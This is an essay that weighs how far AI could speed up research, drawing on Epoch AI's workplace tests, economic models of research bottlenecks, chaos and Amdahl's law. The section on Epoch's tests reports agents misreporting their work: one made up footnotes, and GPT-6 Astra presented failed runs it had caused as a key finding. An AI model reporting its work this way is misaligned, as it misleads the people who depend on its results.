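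A person does all of this together and mostly without trying. A new nurse remembers what colleagues said, and after a year of practice she also sees patients differently. In 2026, commercial agents ordinarily have notes and long context windows, but lasting changes to a model's skills still generally require the developer to train another version. However, a memory file doesn't fade, and other copies of the model can use the notes that one copy writes.

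### Epoch AI's test of real work

If missing local knowledge is a serious handicap, models should do poorly at people's actual jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested this on its own staff's work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his tasks to AI in February 2026. He would not have used any of the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. Its version worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from survey results that Ho supplied. Other agents had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, and one of them made up the footnotes.

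Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test. The tasks, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), fall into five categories and include graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the work by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and a model that meets the whole list could take over the task. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the items on average.

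The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two new ones in its title. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leaders are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). No model reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

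A model can score well on these percentages without producing usable work, because it may meet the easy items on the list and miss the essential one. Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round. But Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, which partly explains why none met the standard on any task. For example, Epoch dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

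Many of the failures don't look like missing context. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone could notice this mistake without knowing Epoch's habits. In November Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. A newcomer to Epoch might reuse existing ideas out of ignorance, but the other two problems look more like poor judgement.

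The cases involving house style are more mixed. Ho blamed the article's failure partly on Claude having too little context about his preferences, and also on weak data analysis and graphs. But he gave Claude two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, and new mistakes appeared as the old ones went away. In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from and still produced a cluttered chart. If the models had the relevant knowledge in front of them and did no better, knowledge was not their only limit. But forty comments and a folder of charts may convey only a fraction of what a designer absorbs in a year at Epoch, and the rest may be tacit.

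The data-centre result is perhaps the best evidence that local knowledge matters. A contractor is skilled but doesn't know the organisation well, so a model that equals a contractor but not an employee may lack knowledge of the organisation. Another possible explanation is that Epoch expects less of contractors.

Freelance work is a useful comparison because freelancers are also outsiders who depend on a client's brief. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI agent's work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8 per cent, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index began. That is fast progress, but the model still fell short on more than four fifths of the projects,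 even though inside knowledge matters less in this work. Many of the projects involve design, video or 3D models, which may be unusually hard for language models. Even so, missing context probably explains only a minority of the failures at Epoch. A cleaner test would be to give Epoch's tasks, with the same files, to skilled people who had never worked there.

### When good advice stops people learning

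All these tests depend on people who can tell good work from bad, and those people learned to do so by doing the work. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens if AI gives people such good advice that they no longer make the effort to learn.

Their mathematical model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. People need both. When they work to understand their own case, they also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a fault and posts the solution online. The programmer's main reward is a working system, so nobody makes the effort for the public benefit.

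Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of specific knowledge, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. *G* is the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful, and it rises with precision, but by less and less. In the simplest version, a person who makes effort *e* expects to gain

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

where the last term is the cost of effort and α, a different constant from the one in the café model, is greater than 1. Effort raises *Y*, and so does advice from an AI system. Because *G* flattens out, people with good advice gain less from working things out themselves, and they make less effort. They are right to, as far as their own interests go.

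The damage comes later. The world changes, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. From one generation to the next,

1/*X*(new) = 1/(*X* + learning) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how much the world has changed. If *X* is 5 and Σ² is 0.1, a generation that learns nothing leaves its successors with 3.3. To keep *X* at 5, it has to add another 5. As AI advice improves, people add less and the stock settles at a lower level. General knowledge multiplies the value of everything else in the formula, so a smaller stock gives the next generation even less reason to learn.

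Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the reward for effort is proportional to √*X*. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by ε per cent, actual effort is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). When ε is above 4, actual effort falls faster than the effort needed as *X* shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero. A large stock can survive, but only while the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point. When ε is below 4, greater accuracy still reduces the stock, but no finite level of accuracy eliminates it.

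An ε above 4 is a very strong response, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive. But their result on welfare doesn't depend on a collapse. In both cases, making advice more accurate may help people up to some point, but eventually makes them worse off in the long run. They suggest deliberately making advice less accurate to keep people learning, though a doctor might find it hard to justify this to the patient who gets the worse advice. Better sharing of what people learn helps in every version of the model and seems a much more attractive remedy.

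Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies finding less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This decline in public contributions doesn't show that people know less, and others had probably already answered some of the missing questions.

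The gloomy result depends heavily on what the model assumes AI cannot do. In the basic version, AI advises people about their own situations, but all general knowledge comes from human effort. The model also assumes that this advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right pill on an AI system's advice gets better without understanding the disease, so this assumption fits only if the AI also needs people to keep its own understanding current. In one extension, AI helps pool what people know, and the results are similar as long as this effect isn't too strong. In another, AI generates new general knowledge by itself, so some knowledge survives even if people stop learning. The other conclusions then hold only if the AI's contribution is not a perfect substitute for people's.

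That is a reasonable condition for today's systems, since they learned most of what they know from people. A general AI could, by definition, also do the research that keeps general knowledge up to date. The more fully it could replace human learners, the less the model would apply. People might still know less, but the shared stock of knowledge would no longer depend on them.

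## How far can thinking replace new observation and experiment?

When nobody has recorded the answer to a question, a general AI has to work it out from what people already know or get someone to make new observations. Thinking uses few resources and endangers nobody, while a study of patients can take years. The advantage of intelligence therefore depends partly on how often thinking alone can answer a question.

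### A message in the stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong case for thinking in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and others dim, so people treat the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, which is half a megabyte, less than most phone photos.

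People notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the string nearly repeats itself every 512 groups, which suggests a grid. To avoid fooling themselves, they show clever students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and check the students' theories against the rest. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under simple rules.

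Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid adds information about acceleration, and by the fifth grid, people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He reasons that a civilisation of clever people would think of general relativity if they had ten years to study each frame, and a fast enough machine could do that much thinking between one frame and the next.

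The story is also good evidence for the other side. After years of work, the best minds on Earth had narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and 128 new bits let them choose one. Later, people reach the aliens' computer network and read their physics papers, which report experiments that people could not have done. They also have to trick an alien into mixing some vials before they can build anything. Thinking lets them learn far more from each observation than the aliens expected, but they still need new observations.

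### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions. A reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses, then shifts probability away from those that predicted the data badly. On average, one bit can eliminate no more than half of the remaining probability. In principle, the 4,194,304 bits of the first grid could single out one hypothesis from a number of equally likely hypotheses that is over 1.2 million digits long. This limit is extremely high, but it is lower when data are redundant, since a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. Data also carry no information about anything they are uncorrelated with, however long someone studies them.

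The standard of perfection he has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning from data. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of

2^(−ℓ)

so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple explanations start ahead of complicated ones. When data arrive, the reasoner throws out every program whose output doesn't match and predicts the next bit from the weighted votes of the rest. If a program of ℓ bits really did produce the data, the total error the reasoner ever makes is limited, and the limit grows only in proportion to ℓ. A universe with short laws would therefore need surprisingly little evidence to give itself away.

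Nobody can carry out this recipe in full. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify these programs, so a computer can't always tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will later print the right answer. It can approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how close it is.

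Even a severely cut-down version of the ideal is hopeless by brute force. There are about 10^30 programs exactly 100 bits long, which is the length of about twelve typed characters. A machine that tested a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. Any real reasoner has to guess which hypotheses are worth trying, and Swanson faced the same difficulty with his millions of pairs of medical findings. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to the ideal.

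### What three frames of an apple contain

Three frames are the fewest that can reveal an acceleration. If the apple's heights in successive frames are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, then the size of

*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁

equals *g* times the square of the time between frames, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 frames a second that is about 1.1 centimetres, which a webcam can easily detect.

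But Newton's and Einstein's theories give predictions for the apple that differ by at most around one part in a billion. One billionth of 1.1 centimetres is about a tenth of the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. The reasoner would therefore have to choose between the theories by simplicity, which favours Newton's law because it takes far fewer symbols to write down.

A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong or at least misleading. The reply takes the claim to be about a mind that has seen three frames and has no other information. On that reading, much depends on what "considering" a theory means. An ideal reasoner considers every theory that a program can express, so its list includes general relativity from the start, along with an enormous number of false theories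 that fit the apple equally well. The practical question is how much evidence it would need to rank general relativity above them. Some of that evidence came from Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers needed many decades of careful observation to notice this.

A general AI would start with a library, unlike a mind with only three frames, so a more useful question is what a reasoner could infer from everything people had recorded by some date.

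### Could a machine have been Einstein?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would accept success as proof of general AI.

General relativity is about the most favourable case for thinking over experiment. Einstein had very few observations that contradicted Newton, and the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had developed the geometry Einstein needed decades earlier. A model that passed a test of rederiving the theory would show that reasoning can sometimes produce a revolutionary theory from existing evidence.

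Several groups have tried versions of the test. The Chinese news article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), based on a report in *Nature*, describes their results as a long way from an Einstein-style breakthrough. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers just imitated the language of old physics.

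Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to know nothing from after 1930. It sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives contain misdated documents and digitisation adds more errors. Such leaks could ruin a test of whether a model can rediscover a known result from earlier texts, since a model that had read one stray page about curved space would seem to have discovered it.

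We can learn little from these failures about what a strong reasoner could do, because the models are so small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters, and Talkie-1930, with 13 billion. TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). A small model trained on so little text, rather than the usual trillions of tokens, would struggle with ordinary physics problems from any period. Old text is scarce, so it may be hard to build a model that reasons as well as today's best but has no information from after 1911.

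In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, which is inventing a new explanation for something puzzling. He distinguishes it from deduction (working out what follows from premises) and induction (finding a general rule in many examples). Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly have done the deductive part of Einstein's work if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. But those assumptions couldn't be deduced from anything, and there were too few data to find them by induction. Zahavy suggests that models of the physical world might supply what language models lack.

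An experiment from July 2026 gives his view some support. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, and hoped that it would infer the law of gravity. Instead, it came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The model had plenty of data, so a shortage of data can't be the only problem.

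"Structurally incapable" is still a strong claim about a type of program that improves every few months. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan himself described the disproof as a genuine conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. He added that it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which is less than Einstein did.

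Einstein's success also depended on later observations. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory in which gravity doesn't bend light. The theory was respectable, and nobody could reject it by reasoning alone. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars close to the eclipsed Sun and found that the Sun's gravity did bend their light.

### Twelve bounces

Some outcomes can't be predicted even with the right theory. Jeffrey Heninger's example, published by the research group AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and separated by gaps *L* of at least 5 centimetres. The rules are simple enough that the ball's path can be drawn with a ruler and compass.

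Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. The ball meets the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, and the direction is wrong by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this to 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d*

Each further bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, therefore grows to at least 5^12 × 10^(−10) metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after twelve bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

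Better instruments help very little. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely only raises that to about twelve. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. More intelligence wouldn't help either, because the calculation isn't what limits the prediction.

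Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give weather as the classic example. Forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations the paper describes do worse than guessing from the usual climate for the place and season. They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They admit that nobody has settled whether atomic-scale uncertainty grows enough in a whole brain to have this effect.

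Chaos limits prediction of particular events more than it limits knowledge in general. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next spring, but can say how often it rains there in spring. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and think a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed. They also point out that the statistics of some systems change unpredictably too, which makes those systems even harder to predict.

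### Steering instead of predicting

People can often get what they want from a chaotic system without predicting it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back. They mostly keep the ball away from the part of the table where its path is chaotic.

Someone can also correct the ball's path as it moves. A machine could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and give it a small push. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction, and the machine could keep correcting it indefinitely. Sometimes a fixed intervention is enough. For example, engineers can hold a double pendulum upright by shaking it rapidly, though it would swing chaotically if left alone.

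Chaos also limits how well people can predict the weather and each other, yet they have built cities and cured diseases. It would prevent a machine from doing much better only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities. Nobody has shown that they have, and continued scientific progress suggests they haven't.

So chaos doesn't severely limit what a general AI could achieve. But the machine that keeps nudging the ball succeeds because it measures the ball again after every bounce. A physician similarly changes a dose after each blood test, without trying to calculate months in advance how the patient's kidneys will respond. Both must keep observing to stay in control, and a system that only thought about the ball or the patient would soon lose track of them.

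### The marginal returns to intelligence

Most research lies somewhere between the falling apple and the pinball table, so more thought would help, but so would more laboratory time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. Where intelligence is already very high, he thinks we should try to work out what else will limit progress.

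Benjamin Jones, who named the burden of knowledge, quantifies this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks. For a cancer drug, these include finding the mutation responsible, working out the shape of a protein, designing a compound, and testing it in cells, animals and people. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

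He describes the last of these with a number θ. If *r* is the output of each task, progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic average, which stays close to the smallest values. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average grows without limit, but the harmonic average stays below 2.

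Jones thinks θ is about −1 in a typical field. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it negative in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. He also gives an example from his own work, where a computer takes a minute to run a regression (a standard statistical method) that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, so other tasks must be holding it back.

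The next step is to ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at everything they do while the research budget stays the same. Let *s* be the share of the budget that now goes on things other than wages, which is about a third, and ρ the share of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

[ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

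At θ = −1, *b* is ½ and the formula becomes 1/[ρ(1 − *s*)]². If people keep all their present tasks, ρ is 1 and progress is 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast.

The factor of 1.5 is squared because machine tasks account for a third of both the delay and the cost. Removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the human tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5.

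However, laboratories also pay for things that AI would not improve, such as buildings, electricity, microscopes and centrifuges. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, progress is 1/(5/6)², or 1.44, times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If AI does all the existing machine tasks and 25 per cent of the human tasks, progress is 4 times as fast. If it does all the machine tasks and 90 per cent of the human tasks, progress is 225 times as fast.

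The table gives these four cases at θ = −1, and what the same formulas imply if tasks depend on each other more strongly (θ = −2) or less strongly (θ = −½).

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All existing machine tasks | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All of these and 25% of human tasks | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
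| All of these and 90% of human tasks | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

The pace of progress depends much more on which tasks people still have to do than on how productive machines become at their existing tasks. Making machines a hundred times as productive at those tasks would make progress 2.04 times as fast, and making them infinitely productive would raise that only to 2.25. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at many times human speed. Jones calculates that, at θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible, however capable it is. If AI took over 80 per cent of them, a tenfold improvement in the machines would be enough to reach that acceleration.

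A tenfold acceleration is a very demanding standard, because a much smaller one would still have a large effect over time. If AI raised productivity growth in the United States from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, which is roughly the 1.44-fold case, the standard of living after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The estimate of −1 for θ comes from comparing teams of people, and nobody knows whether it would hold for machines that were thousands of times better at some tasks. At 90 per cent automation, changing θ from −1 to −½ multiplies the speed-up by fifteen, as the right-hand side of the table shows.

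Jones's formulas also describe only the initial jump, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder as a field advances. New machines can also create new work for people. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall pointed out that computers had transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a high share of the important ones. A slow field can hold back the economy even if others advance quickly, just as a cure for heart disease adds fewer years to people's lives if they still die of cancer.

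However, a clever system may find a way to avoid a task that seems necessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Laboratories used to spend years finding such shapes by experiment, so here calculation has replaced observation. It worked because AlphaFold could learn from the many protein shapes biologists had already measured. Jones's model can include this as a task that AI has taken over, but it can't predict how many other experiments can be replaced. He notes that AlphaFold has not by itself made drug development much faster.

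### Theorems and tablets

How far thinking can replace experiment therefore varies greatly between fields. In pure mathematics almost every task is thinking, and the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 required no laboratory. Jones expects a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in mathematics and software, but only modestly where experiments are a large part of the work.

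In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) compares fields by dividing innovation into four stages: choosing a question, thinking of an idea, designing something and testing it. For drugs, the design stage means finding a useful molecule among about 10^60 candidates, and AI has made this much easier. The testing stage means clinical trials, which take over ten years and cost around $2 billion per drug. In software, a program can do the testing too, so an AI system can go through all four stages thousands of times without physical experiments, though it would still have to find out whether people liked the result.

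Discovering new materials is more like developing drugs. In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. He compared this to labeling closed doors along a corridor. Someone still has to make each material and test whether it is useful.

Oettl's arithmetic is more optimistic than Jones's. He multiplies the productivity of the four stages together:

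research productivity = question × idea × design × testing

If a formula multiplies the stages together, making the design stage ten times better makes the whole process ten times better, even if testing never improves. Unlike Jones's harmonic average, this formula lets one stage make up for another without limit, even though Oettl says that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the rest.

Which view is closer to the truth for drugs may depend on whether people want more drugs or want them sooner. Suppose one candidate in ten passes its trials, and a very good reasoner could pick only the ones that would pass. The same number of trials would then produce ten times as many drugs, consistent with Oettl's formula. But better selection alone wouldn't get each drug to patients any faster. If finding a candidate takes five years and testing it takes ten, even an unlimited improvement in thinking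 would bring the drug to patients only five years sooner, by eliminating the first stage.

### What agents can do in an AI laboratory

Jones's model needs an estimate of the share of research tasks that AI can do, and AI companies have begun to measure this on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished unaided 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

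The average combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the process of running a trained model.

The 46 per cent success rate should not be put into Jones's formula, where it would give a limit of nearly eight times the present rate of progress, because it isn't the share of all research work that AI can do. It covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, and finding out which attempts failed adds new work for people. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, so an estimate of the share that AI can do may be out of date before anyone uses it.

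### Getting more from each experiment

Even where experiments are unavoidable, a good researcher needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this for AI models in *TasteVal* by giving models and human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The problems were new, so nobody could look up the solutions.

The model or person being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code in every case, which separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within 120 hours of real time. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the subject for 4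 to 16 hours beforehand. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

They then compared how much computing the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

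This is about the most direct measure available of how far thinking can replace experiment. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient needs about 43 per cent as much experimental computing, with better choices making up for the other 57 per cent. The estimate comes from only eight problems, so it is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to a computing saving of 13 to 77 per cent.

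Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency at reaching a good result with few experiments has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. But their final scores, regardless of the computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which drug trials lack. A researcher who can run another experiment within hours learns from each mistake almost immediately, whereas one who waits years for a result may get only a few chances in a career. Good judgement might matter more when each trial is so expensive, but it is also harder to acquire then.

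*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. This is closer to deciding which problems are worth solving, which the experts and models in *TasteVal* didn't have to do. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for the researchers with one another. Agreement is an imperfect measure of judgement because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

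## What do speed, copies and shared learning add?

Jaffe and Sherburn compared one AI model at a time with individual experts. A model's owner can also run it faster, run thousands of copies at once, or pass on what one copy learns to all the others. A human expert cannot be sped up or copied, and can pass on what they learn only slowly.

Sotala surveyed these and other advantages of digital minds in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reprinted in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Both described machines that did not exist yet, and some of the advantages fit the systems of 2026 much better than others.

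### Faster thought

Serial power is how quickly a mind can carry out steps that have to follow one another. In Sotala's example, a mind with twice a person's serial power could do two seconds' worth of thinking in every second. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. The brain makes up for its slower neurons by doing many things at once, but anything it does in under a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence.

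A machine would think ten million times faster than a brain only if it needed as few steps per thought, and language models need far more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 performed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. It also puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, roughly 8 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second from a model, about four times the human rate.

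But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Generating them at 35 tokens a second takes between 48 minutes and 8 hours, so by this measure GPT-5 was at best slightly faster than a person. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and a provider can serve each user faster by putting fewer users on each machine. Even so, current models are far from being ten million times faster than people at serial thought.

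AI models have a much bigger lead over people in reading than in writing. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can process all the tokens of a document together. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, would need about a millisecond to read 8,000 tokens under ideal conditions. A person might take 25 minutes to read the same text, which is about 6,000 words.

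### Thinking about more at once

Computers have recently gained more from doing many calculations in parallel than from doing each one faster. Sotala suggests that this extra parallel power could give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it pursue several trains of thought and consider more factors in a decision. This assumes that the mind's methods can use the extra hardware. He points out that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence within and across species, which is suggestive but rather indirect evidence.

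Bostrom says people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at a time, and he thinks a machine with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people have to work through slowly. Machines can also be much larger than brains without signals taking longer to cross them. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so a signal can cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second only if the brain is less than about 60 centimetres across. A machine whose signals travelled at the speed of light could be about 1,500 kilometres across with the same delay.

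In 2026, the closest AI equivalent to human working memory is the context window, which takes about a million tokens in the leading models. It holds more than the four or five chunks a person can keep in mind, but a model can have text in its window without grasping how it all fits together, as Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI suggests.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times faster

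Developers can also use parallel hardware to run several copies of a model on one task. Suppose a task takes one copy 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split among copies but 5 cannot, perhaps because someone has to settle the plan first and check the result at the end. A thousand copies would finish the 95 hours of work in under six minutes. The other 5 hours would take as long as before, so the whole task would take 5.095 hours, 19.6 times as fast as with one copy.

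The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If *f* is the fraction of the work that can be split and *n* the number of copies, the speed-up is

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

As *n* grows, *f*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). When *f* is 0.95, the speed-up cannot exceed 20, however many copies there are.

| Share of the task that can be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
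|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

An owner with a hundred copies and a task that is 95 per cent splittable gains little by buying another nine hundred. Finding a way to split 99 per cent of the work would triple the speed-up with the same hardware. Faster copies also help, because they shorten the 5 per cent of the work that can't be split as well as the 95 per cent that can. A thousand copies, each running twice as fast, would finish the task 39 times as fast as one copy at the original speed.

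However, speed and extra copies depend on the same chips. For each token, Kimi's rack has to read all the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes, which takes nearly a millisecond. A single read can serve hundreds of users, so extra copies add little time at first. In Epoch AI's idealised figures, this saving runs out at about 870 users per rack. Beyond that, adding copies slows every copy down without raising the rack's total output.

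Sotala also cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl, which observed that people with more processors usually take on a bigger problem. The part that can be split grows, while the part that cannot stays about the same size. If the owner in the example still has 100 hours, a thousand copies can do 95,000 hours of splittable work. Extra copies therefore help a lot with searching a DNA database, where there is always more DNA to look at, but much less with diagnosing one patient.

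Amdahl's formula leaves out the work of combining the copies' results, which grows with the number of copies. A thousand copies make almost 500,000 pairs, so they can't all keep in touch. The formula also assumes that *f* is known. For a drug or a new material, the part of the work that can't be sped up includes the experiments, and may be far more than 5 per cent of the total.

### Copies as workers and colleagues

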